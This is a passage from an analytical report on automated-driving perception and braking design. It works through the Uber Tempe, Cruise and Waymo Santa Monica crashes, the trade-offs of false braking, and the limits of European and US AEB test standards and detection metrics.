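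How much protection a second system adds depends on whether the two fail in the same situations. Suppose an ADS fails to brake for one hazard in 1,000 and an AEB for one in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both systems fail for one hazard in 10,000. If the same unusual outlines cause both systems to fail, so that the AEB fails in half the cases where the ADS does, both fail for one hazard in 2,000. A second system that measures only distance and movement would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the classifier. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while the ADS was driving, which the NTSB considered an added layer of safety.

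### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The Cruise crash mentioned earlier shows a class-agnostic response in a working robotaxi. On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing in front of a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan that had just started from a traffic light. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic made her stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructs the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The times below count back from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

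| Time to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| 2.0 s | The robotaxi loses track of her; from here it tracks and classifies her only intermittently |
| 0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| 0.41 s | The robotaxi's collision checker predicts an imminent collision |
| 0.3 s | The robotaxi correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
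| 0.25 s | The robotaxi sends commands to steer and brake |
| Impact | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |

The commands at 0.25 seconds were a response to "occupied space" immediately ahead and did not require the robotaxi to identify a pedestrian. It made an emergency stop in case the object was a vulnerable road user. Koopman counts this among the things that went right. By then the software had largely lost track of the pedestrian, and a car that required a steady "pedestrian" label before braking might not have braked at all.

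But the car braked so late that it had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her, whereas braking as soon as she entered its lane would have avoided the collision. By the time it braked, 0.53 of the 0.78 seconds available had passed. Koopman's timeline does not include when the software first registered the occupied space, so it is unclear whether the sensors were slow to register her or the software was slow to act.

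The class would also have been useful earlier. The robotaxi had detected a person standing in a traffic lane with a car driving towards her, and its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact. A human driver might have slowed down at that point, but a class-agnostic rule would not have required the robotaxi to slow, because its lane was still empty.

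About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the robotaxi began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, and dragged her for about 6 metres. Occupied space had been enough reason to stop, but to determine whether it was safe to move again, the robotaxi needed to detect that it had hit a person and locate her.

Koopman worked from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one heavily redacted, and he advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible. Because the delay in braking reflects poorly on Cruise, the reports' account of it is more credible.

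### Position and movement

The main objection to class-agnostic braking is that an object's position does not indicate whether it will enter the car's path. A post at the kerb and a person waiting to cross fill much the same cells in an occupancy grid, but only the person might step into the road.

Supporters can reply that software can measure movement without knowing the class. Dynamic grids measure it cell by cell, and RSS includes a "naive prediction" that extends an object's current position, speed and acceleration into the future. This would probably have been enough in Tempe, because Herzberg was already walking across the road when the sensors first detected her.

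The reply is weaker for people standing still, since their velocity is zero until they set off. RSS assumes that a standing pedestrian may start in any direction, which with the values above requires a margin of only half a metre. A car could keep that distance from every unidentified upright object, including posts. People walking towards the kerb are harder to allow for, because a margin of 2.4 metres would make the car brake for many who were about to stop at the edge of the road.

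Straight-line predictions also fail on bends. After two seconds, an oncoming car travelling at 20 m/s on a curve with a radius of 200 metres will be about 4 metres from its predicted position, roughly the width of a lane. A system that ignored classes and lane markings could therefore predict a head-on collision with a car that was following the road. Uber's rule that vehicles follow their lane prevents this mistake, but it also kept the system from predicting Herzberg's crossing.

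Developers can limit unnecessary braking by using a class-agnostic rule only in the last two or three seconds before a predicted collision. In that period, measured position and movement trigger hard braking whatever the object's label. Before then, the classifier and the map can guide gentle adjustments, where a wrong guess does little harm. A straight-line prediction is still useful over two or three seconds because a person cannot change direction enough to make it useless, and a car on a gentle bend stays close to it. The earlier the rule takes over, the more often the vehicle will brake for something that would not have been in the way.

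## Braking time lost to a late class, and the cost of false braking

Braking for every uncertain object means braking for many that pose no danger, but a system that waits to be sure may leave too little distance to stop. How long it can wait depends on the car's speed and how hard the software is allowed to brake. The NTSB published both figures for the Tempe crash, which makes it possible to estimate the braking time lost to each of Uber's rules.

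### The latest moment to brake

A car travelling at speed v that decelerates at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in d/v seconds, so the latest moment to start braking is at a time to impact of

t = v / (2a).

At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), a vehicle travels 2 metres during each 0.1 seconds of classification delay. Any further delay before the brakes act adds to this distance.

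If the car starts to brake with only a distance d left, and d is too short for a full stop, it hits the object at

v_impact = √(v² − 2ad).

A car that starts braking τ seconds too late hits the pedestrian at a speed of √(2avτ). At an initial speed v of 20 m/s and a deceleration a of 7 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds gives an impact speed of 5.3 m/s (12 mph). Half a second gives 11.8 m/s, and a full second gives 16.7 m/s. The first tenth of a second adds more to the impact speed than any later tenth, because a car braking to a stop loses half its speed in the last quarter of the distance.

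Uber's ADS could brake at no more than 7 m/s², or 0.71 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Uber also limited the jerk, which is the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. At that rate the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Starting from 20 m/s, it travels almost 26 metres in that time and loses only 4.9 m/s. With a jerk limit j, the stopping distance becomes

d = v² / (2a) + va / (2j) − a³ / (24j²).

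The Volvo itself could brake harder, at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on the road where the crash happened, according to Tempe police findings reported by the NTSB.

The table applies these formulas to a car travelling at 20 m/s. The last column assumes that the car starts to respond 24 metres from the pedestrian, or 1.2 seconds before impact, which is when Uber's ADS recognised the emergency. The results are calculated, not measured.

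| How the car brakes | Distance to stop | Latest start before impact | Impact speed from 24 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 g at once | 22 m | 1.1 s | Stops about 2 m short |
| 7 m/s² at once | 29 m | 1.4 s | 8 m/s (18 mph) |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | 32 m | 1.6 s | 11 m/s (24 mph) |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | 42 m | 2.1 s | 16 m/s (35 mph) |
| As above, after one second without braking | 62 m | 3.1 s | Almost 20 m/s (45 mph) |

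The real Volvo was going slightly slower, at 43.2 mph, and was about 22 metres away. Using those figures changes the impact speeds in the middle three rows by less than half a metre per second.

The table leaves out processing time, the time the brakes need to build up pressure, and any steering. These omissions matter most in the first row, where the car has less than 0.1 seconds to spare. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to act, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 6 m/s instead of stopping in time.

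The table also treats the person as standing still. A car that braked at 7 m/s² from 24 metres would arrive about half a second later than one that kept its speed, and at 1.7 m/s Herzberg would have walked another 0.9 metres in that time. The front right of the Volvo struck her while she was walking towards that side, so she might have got out of its path, as she did in most of Volvo's simulated runs. With the 5 m/s³ limit, she would have walked only about 15 centimetres further.

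Even with Uber's limits, the ADS had about 3.5 seconds after first detecting Herzberg to predict that she would cross its path. A correct prediction 2.1 seconds before impact would have been early enough, regardless of how the system classified her.

### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. When the ADS detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the ADS checked the hazard and calculated an alternative path, and the vehicle operator could take over. The ADS did not alert the operator when the second began.

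Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms. If the ADS identified a hazard that did not exist, the car might make an extreme manoeuvre. Uber relied on the operator to recognise real emergencies.

If the hazard remained after one second and the operator had not taken over, the ADS braked as hard as its braking and jerk limits allowed, provided that this could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake at full strength only to make a crash less severe.

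Under these rules, an object in the lane that is not moving along the road becomes an emergency about 2.1 seconds before impact at 20 m/s. If the ADS recognised the danger earlier than that, it could brake normally. If it recognised the danger later, it waited one second, which left at most 1.1 seconds, too little for a full stop within the limits. Full braking after action suppression would therefore have been possible only if the situation had eased during the wait, for instance if the person had moved almost clear of the lane. The 3.1 seconds in the table is how early a car would have to recognise the danger if it always waited one second. Uber's ADS would not have waited at that point, because the situation would not yet have counted as an emergency.

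In Tempe, only 0.2 seconds remained before impact when action suppression ended. Braking that built up at 5 m/s³ would have reduced the speed by just 0.1 m/s in that time, so the ADS's design of not braking hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash made almost no difference at that stage. But the design would have mattered if Uber had removed only action suppression. With 1.2 seconds left, the ADS could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it would have started the gradual slowdown one second earlier instead of braking hard.

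If the ADS had been designed to reduce the severity of crashes it could not avoid, and had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph with the 5 m/s³ jerk limit in place, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. Without the jerk limit, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph. The jerk limit attracted less attention than the one-second wait, but Uber would have had to change both, and also let the ADS brake to reduce the severity of unavoidable crashes, to lower the impact speed substantially.

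The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but it formally found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. The arithmetic supports that finding as a judgement about the design, although in this crash the rule took effect too late to matter much.

### What Uber changed

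After the crash, Uber changed its prediction rules and gradually removed action suppression, first shortening the suppression period to less than a second and testing the effect. The ADS also began braking hard when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, so the car could reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

Uber told the NTSB that these changes had not increased false alarms, meaning hard braking for emergencies that the ADS had falsely detected. If so, its original reason for action suppression was weaker than it had thought. But Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, and the NTSB's report does not give the number of miles or braking events the claim is based on.

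The low speed makes the task much easier. With the new limits, a car at 25 mph can stop in about 11 metres, so it can wait until 1.0 second before impact to brake. At 45 mph it needs 32 metres and must brake 1.6 seconds before impact. An object 11 metres away returns almost nine times as many lidar points as the same object at 32 metres, and its path has to be predicted over a shorter time, which leaves less room for error. Uber's result is therefore weak evidence of how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at the speed it was driving in Tempe.

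### Waiting for more frames

Developers usually reduce false braking by making the software wait to brake until it has detected a hazard in several frames in a row. An invented example illustrates how this delays braking. The software processes ten frames a second. In one frame out of 100, it detects an object in the car's path that isn't there. It detects a real object in nine frames out of ten. It brakes only after k detections in a row.

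In an hour the software processes 36,000 frames, so the number of false braking events per hour is

36,000 × 0.99 × 0.01ᵏ.

If a real hazard comes into view 2.0 seconds before impact, a car travelling at 20 m/s with Uber's later limits must start braking at least 1.6 seconds before impact, which leaves four frames to decide. For k = 3, the chance of three detections in a row within those four frames is 0.9³ + 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 80 percent.

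| Detections required in a row | False braking events in 1,000 hours | Real hazards for which the car brakes too late to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 3,600 | 3% |
| 3 | 36 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 34% |

If there is one such hazard in 1,000 hours, going from four frames to three causes about 240 extra false braking events for each hazard that the car now stops for. Going from three to two causes about 20,000. A developer who cares about pedestrians could still prefer three frames to two, since 20,000 hard stops in traffic could easily injure more people than they protect. Braking too late to stop can still reduce the impact speed. If the third detection comes one frame late, the car hits at about 5 m/s instead of 20.

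The choice becomes much harder if the software must classify an object as well as detect it before braking. In an earlier example, the classifier ranked the wrong class highest in 31 percent of frames. If the car brakes only after three "pedestrian" labels in a row, the chance of getting them within four frames is 0.69³ × 1.31, or 43 percent. The car would then brake too late for 57 percent of these pedestrians, even if it detected them all in every frame. A rule that counted detections instead of labels would avoid most of this delay.

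The example overstates the benefit of waiting because it treats each false detection as independent of the last. A cloud of steam or a reflection from a wet road can last for many frames, and extra frames would then remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests. This may be why Uber chose a whole second, or ten frames at this rate. If false detections were independent, four frames would already have reduced false alarms to one in about 2,800 hours. Uber may also have chosen such a long wait to give the operator time to act, although without an alert the operator first had to notice the hazard.

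Software can also brake gently while it checks. If a car at 20 m/s waits half a second and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 38.6 metres to stop. If it brakes at 3 m/s² during that half second, it needs 34.1 metres. This recovers almost half of the 10 metres lost to waiting, and a false alarm slows the car by only 1.5 m/s. Uber's ADS did not do this during action suppression.

### Harm from false braking

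False braking endangers the people behind the car. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one second apart, and the first brakes at 7 m/s² for no reason. If the second driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first while travelling about 10 m/s faster. The second driver is following too closely, as many drivers do.

Uber had some reason to worry that false braking would cause rear-end crashes. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test vehicles were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking. Some drivers may have hit a car that was waiting at a junction, so the figure does not show how often false braking was the cause.

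The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in May 2024 after two motorcycles ran into the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024). Zoox issued a recall over abrupt braking in 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Test drivers were still reporting hard braking in July 2026.

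Hard braking also injures people inside the vehicle. In August 2026 TechCrunch published a review of injury data that employers had submitted to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. According to SlashGear, sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* puts the number at "upwards of 20". Both articles drew on TechCrunch's review, so they do not confirm each other.

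Mogg (2026) writes in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a vehicle braked for no known reason. In at least two other cases the vehicle braked hard without a clear cause, so Waymo's software may have detected an obstacle that was not there. Zoox drivers described sudden braking for nonexistent road debris.

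Not all of these injuries came from false braking. Some Zoox vehicles stopped abruptly because an internal fault had shut down the whole automated system. SlashGear also describes a test driver who was badly hurt and missed 175 days of work after a vehicle braked for children. That vehicle was presumably right to brake, but it would have had to recognise the children earlier to stop more smoothly.

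Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles its vehicles had driven with human operators. Both points are reasonable, but comparing braking rules requires knowing how often the vehicles braked unnecessarily without injuring anyone, and the injury reports cover only employees who were hurt.

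The record of Waymo's driverless service also suggests that its mistakes now lean towards caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Where Waymo's vehicles were at fault, they were mostly too cautious, for example by stopping on a freeway. The review relied on Waymo's own crash reports and left out minor crashes, where the pattern might differ.

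Regulators can test for false braking directly. The US standard for AEB that NHTSA adopted in 2024 includes runs in which the car must not brake hard as it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. These runs can catch a system that reliably misreads a particular object, but they would probably miss one that brakes without cause every 28 hours, like the three-frame software in the example above.

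### Errors in position

An ADS that has too little room to stop may steer as well as brake, and it then needs the other road user's exact position. *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes* (Galloway, 2023), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, examined how errors in measuring that position affect crashes between an automated vehicle and another car.

Galloway first used US crash data to select common types of collision at intersections, such as a car turning left across another's path. A test car with cameras and lidar then drove through these situations on a closed road to determine the errors in its measurements of the other vehicle's position, heading and speed. Finally, Galloway simulated the crashes twice, once with perfect measurements and once with the measured errors. The simulated vehicle tried to avoid the crash by braking alone or by braking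 while steering left or right, and a statistical model estimated how badly the occupants would be injured.

The errors changed the estimated injury risk, mainly by changing the direction of the force on the vehicles. The size of the change depended on the type of crash and the manoeuvre. An ADS that chose its manoeuvre by comparing such estimates could therefore choose the wrong one, even if it had classified the other car correctly and in time.

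This result is hard to apply to the Tempe crash. Galloway did not simulate pedestrians, whose injuries depend much less on the collision angle. The simulations also varied the size of the measurement errors, not the length of the delay. But they support treating errors in position and movement as a separate source of risk. For example, no change to the braking limits would have corrected the ADS's plan to steer into Herzberg's path.

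### The Santa Monica collision

The ADS in Tempe had several seconds to respond. A driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, had far less time on 23 January 2026, when a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school at about 8:30 a.m. and hurried across the road. The Waymo struck her, and she reported minor injuries.

Waymo said its system detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" from behind a stopped vehicle (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The company also said the car braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that, in a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

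If the car braked at a constant 7 m/s², it took about 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. It would have needed another half a metre to stop, which a car at 17 mph covers in 0.07 seconds. Waymo's figure for the human driver corresponds to braking about 0.3 seconds later than Waymo's car did. A system running at ten frames a second would have lost its whole advantage over that driver by waiting for three more frames.

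In its statement, Waymo discusses detection but does not say when the system classified the girl as a pedestrian or whether it had to do so before braking. The collision is therefore evidence that an ADS can respond quickly to a person who suddenly appears, but not that this one classified her quickly. The girl was also on foot in daylight, without a bicycle, so her outline was probably easier to recognise than Herzberg's.

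Federal investigators have confirmed only part of Waymo's account. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary summary from March, states that the car was travelling at 17 mph and that video shows it braking. It gives no impact speed or detection time. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

The summary also corrects an early description of the scene. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the NTSB, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign, and the girl got out of the last one and crossed between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. A line of cars dropping off children outside a school is a more obvious warning that a child might step into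 the road than a single parked SUV is.

NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo was cautious enough for the time and place, including whether it kept to the speed limits. The car was in a 25 mph school zone, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres before the point of impact. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and started braking at the same point, it would have stopped just before reaching the girl. This is true for any constant deceleration, because 15² is less than 17² − 6², but it relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed.

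The software can slow the car near a queue of cars outside a school without detecting or classifying a child. Slowing down also avoids most of the harm from false braking, because a car already moving slowly can wait longer before it has to brake hard.

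## Whether tests can cover rare appearances

Children get out of cars near schools every weekday, so developers can plan for them. People pushing bicycles across fast roads at night are much rarer, and a test fleet may drive for a long time before it encounters enough of them to show how reliably it handles them. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles.

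Some of the software's mistakes may have gone unnoticed even over that mileage. When an operator takes over early, engineers can discover a mistake only by replaying the recording to see what the software would have done.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of encounters, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean record still allows, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

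(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. Uber's test cars had killed nobody on their loops in Tempe before March 2018. But 50,000 loops without a death show only that fatal crashes happen less than about once in 17,000 loops, or once in 187,000 miles. US traffic kills roughly one person per 90 million miles driven, so Uber's record was compatible with a death rate several hundred times the national one.

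Covering one particular kind of pedestrian takes even more testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that one pedestrian in 2,000 pushes a bicycle and that one encounter in 20 happens at night.

| What the developer wants to show about people pushing bicycles | Encounters needed | Pedestrians the fleet must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1 in 100, no failures | 300 | 600,000 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, no failures | 3,000 | 6 million |
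| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, one failure | 4,700 | 9.5 million |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at night, no failures | 3,000 | 120 million |

The encounters also have to be independent. Fifty frames of one man with his bicycle count as a single encounter, and seeing the same man on the same street the next morning adds little evidence. Changing the software makes earlier results weaker evidence, because the new version may fail where the old one did not. A fleet that passes 10,000 pedestrians a day needs 600 days to reach 6 million, and few developers go that long without changing their software.

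Track testing is much quicker when developers already know which shape to test. At five minutes a run, 3,000 runs with a dummy and a bicycle take 250 hours. But every run repeats the same outline, so the results apply to that dummy and bicycle and are weak evidence of how the system would classify a tall woman in a long coat walking a cargo bike.

### The targets in European ratings

Official track tests use far fewer runs. They also test the automatic emergency braking (AEB) in ordinary cars, not a whole automated driving system (ADS). In the Tempe crash, the car's AEB was switched off. These tests are still the closest thing to a public standard on which road users a car must be able to brake for.

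Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out the tests behind Europe's main car safety ratings. Its targets for people outside cars are an adult pedestrian, a child pedestrian, an adult on a bicycle and a motorcyclist. The standard crossing tests for pedestrians and cyclists are these:

| Target | Target's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking from the near side of the road | 5 km/h | Day and night |
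| Adult running from the far side | 8 km/h | Day and night |
| Child emerging from behind parked vehicles | 5 km/h | Day and night |
| Cyclist from the near side | 15 km/h | Day |
| Cyclist from behind an obstruction | 10 km/h | Day |
| Cyclist from the far side | 20 km/h | Day |

The car drives at 10 to 60 km/h in all six tests. Other tests have pedestrians and cyclists moving along the road, or crossing as the car turns.

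None of the tests includes a person pushing a bicycle. The closest to the Tempe crash is the one in which an adult crosses from the far side at night, since Herzberg came from the Volvo's left. The protocol allows a variation in which the dummy moves 2 km/h more slowly, at about her walking speed. But the Volvo was travelling at about 71 km/h, faster than the car in any of the crossing tests.

The test scenes are also simple. The protocol bans silhouettes similar to the target from the background, which makes the results repeatable but removes one source of misclassification. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues describe today's physical rating tests as greatly simplified and idealised in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*. They cite evidence that AEB performs worse as clothing, lighting and surroundings become more realistic.

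In their German sample of 1,017 crashes in which the car and the pedestrian crossed on straight paths, 62 percent happened where there was no designated crossing. In their Swedish sample of fatal crashes of this type, 57 percent happened at night, dusk or dawn. The bicycle was therefore the only rare feature of the Tempe crash. A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in the dark is an ordinary case that any test programme should include.

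Since 2026 Euro NCAP has also awarded points for robustness, meaning that the system still works when one condition changes. One of the listed conditions is the target's "appearance", such as its colour, accessories or shape, and a pushed bicycle could presumably count as an accessory. The manufacturer submits data from real driving to show that the system can detect and classify such objects, and the laboratory does not test this condition on the track. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has a section for this classification evidence.

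Manufacturers can gain little from the score for handling differences in pedestrians' appearance. Robustness in the pedestrian tests is worth 1 of the 20 points for pedestrians and cyclists. The protocol divides that point among all the conditions that apply, so if ten apply to each test, appearance is worth a tenth of a point.

One optional layout in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) places bicycles near a pedestrian. Two parked bicycles stand a metre apart, and the adult dummy walks past 1.0 to 1.5 metres beyond the nearer one. The car's sensors briefly register wheels close to a walking person, so the layout could reveal software that merges the two. But the bicycles stay still while the dummy moves, which makes them easier to separate than a person and the bicycle they are pushing. If the laboratory runs the check, it picks at random from 13 layouts for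 crossing pedestrians, including this one.

Laboratories do few runs even with the standard targets. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at every combination of speed and impact point, and the laboratory usually checks three of these predictions in a standard pedestrian test. If the three were a random sample, passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The checks are reasonably good at their purpose, which is to catch manufacturers whose predictions are wrong, but they cannot establish how often the car would fail on the road.

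### The US standard and its dates

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, while Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 is US law. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new light vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. The Tempe Volvo was travelling at just under 45 mph.

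The standard's pedestrian targets are an adult and a child mannequin, and it has no cyclist target, so nothing in it resembles a person with a bicycle. NHTSA has studied two-wheelers separately. In *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses to 2-Wheeled Road Users*, Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues (2026) drove four vehicles towards dummy bicycles and motorcycles that were stopped, moving slowly or braking ahead. All the approaches were from behind, so none presented a bicycle side-on as in Tempe. They also compared the dummies' radar reflections with the limits in international standards, because a dummy that reflects radar differently from a real bicycle could make a system look better or worse than it is.

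The compliance date remains uncertain. NHTSA (2024) set it at 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), an amendment that November, corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian but kept the main requirements. A car industry group challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month, and it was still on hold in spring 2026.

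On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. This is a notice of proposed rulemaking, so the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* and Land Line's *NHTSA* report the extension as settled.

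NHTSA doubts that manufacturers can comply in time. CollisionWeek reports that in the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB struggled at high speeds and in low light, the conditions of the Tempe crash. Safety advocates call the deadline extension unnecessary. The test results can support either side, since they show both that the technology is not ready and that cars on sale need the improvement.

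The government's separate rating programme was due to cover pedestrian AEB from the 2026 model year, but Shepardson (2025) reports that NHTSA also postponed this update by a year, after carmakers complained about missing test procedures.

### Reflective clothing

A change of clothes can be enough to make a system fail even if it does well in a standard test. In a test published in January 2025, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the road lighting and dressed the dummy in different outfits, including plain black clothing, a reflective jacket and reflective strips like those on road workers' uniforms.

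The Honda and the Mazda each hit the dummy in more than 80 percent of runs, while the Subaru hit it only once. Reflective strips, which help human drivers notice a pedestrian, did not reliably help the Honda and the Mazda, and in some conditions made them respond worse than to black clothing. The Subaru's result shows that the clothing did not make the dummy impossible to avoid. Honda and Mazda could have found the problem with a few days of track testing.

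The test recorded braking and collisions, not the software's labels, so it does not show whether the software failed to detect the dummy or misclassified it. It also covered only three car models, too few to show how common the problem is. But these are production cars, and road workers in reflective strips are not an unusual group of pedestrians.

### How average precision hides delay

Track tests at least penalise delay, since a car that brakes late hits the dummy faster. Average precision, the usual score for detection software, does not penalise delay, since the order of the frames does not affect it. To calculate it, researchers collect every object the software reported in every frame and sort the reports by confidence. They then go down the list, calculating precision (the share of reports so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all real objects found so far) at each step.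 Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Suppose that 100 pedestrians are each visible for ten seconds at ten frames a second, which makes 10,000 chances to detect one. Two detectors each miss 1,000 of these and never report anything false:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missed | The first ten for each person | One in ten, at random |
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
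| Average delay before first detection | 1 second | About 0.01 seconds |
| Distance travelled meanwhile at 20 m/s | 20 metres | About 0.2 metres |

The scores are identical, but only detector B leaves the car time to brake for someone who appears 35 metres ahead. A detector that missed only the one pedestrian pushing a bicycle, but missed them in every frame, would score 0.99.

Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, proposed measuring the delay directly by counting the frames from an object's first appearance to its first correct detection. A detector could cut this delay to almost nothing by reporting objects everywhere, so they compared detectors at the same level of false detections and averaged the delay over several levels. They tested a range of video detectors on recordings chosen for this purpose. Most of the methods designed to make video detection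 faster or more accurate kept their average precision but greatly increased the delay.

Later benchmarks measure time in other ways. The nuScenes tracking benchmark reports how long the software takes to start tracking each object, and the longest gap in the track afterwards. If the software never tracks an object, both figures equal the full time the object was present, so complete misses still count in the average. But the benchmark ranks entries by a different measure, so software that is slow to start tracking can still come first. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) compares each output with the scene at the moment the output is ready, rather than with the frame it came from, so the software's computing time counts against it.

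Mao and colleagues measure delay only up to the first correct detection, even if the label changes in the next frame. In the earlier example of classification delay, their measure would give 1.0 second, half the true delay.

An average is also a poor summary if the software never labels some people correctly. Suppose it correctly labels eight of ten people pushing bicycles within 0.3 seconds, one after 2 seconds and one never. The median delay is at most 0.3 seconds, which looks excellent, and the mean is undefined. A more useful figure is the share of people whose label is still wrong when the car must start braking. If they first appear 3.0 seconds before impact and the car needs 2.1 seconds to stop, it must start braking within 0.9 seconds, and that share is two in ten.

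### Searching fleet recordings

Developers who want more rare cases can search their existing recordings, but the obvious search relies on the classifier's labels. If the software labels people pushing bicycles as cyclists, a search for "pedestrian with bicycle" will miss the recordings the developers need.

Engineers could avoid this by searching for suspicious behaviour, which doesn't require anyone to have thought of the shape beforehand. They could look for objects whose label changed three or more times before they crossed a lane, which would have found the Herzberg case. They could also look for objects labelled as bicycles that cross the road at walking speed, which would catch some of the cases where the label was wrong but never changed.

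Suppose one result in ten from such a search is a person pushing a bicycle, compared with one pedestrian in 2,000 on the road. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each result would need 250 hours to find 3,000 of them. The search saves reviewing time, but the fleet must still have passed 6 million pedestrians, even if the search misses nobody. The failure rate among the results is also higher than on the road because the search favours difficult cases, so it can't be used to estimate risk without correcting for that selection.

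Recent datasets suggest how much driving it takes to record rare situations. In 2025 Waymo released about 4,000 recorded segments for testing driving models, selected for situations that occur less than 0.03 percent of the time. The same year *RefAV*, by Davidson and colleagues, tested whether software could find situations described in ordinary language, using 10,000 descriptions drawn from 1,000 recordings. General vision-language models did poorly when simply applied to the task. Many of the descriptions concern how several road users move in relation to each other, which a model cannot judge from one image.

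### Altered and generated scenes

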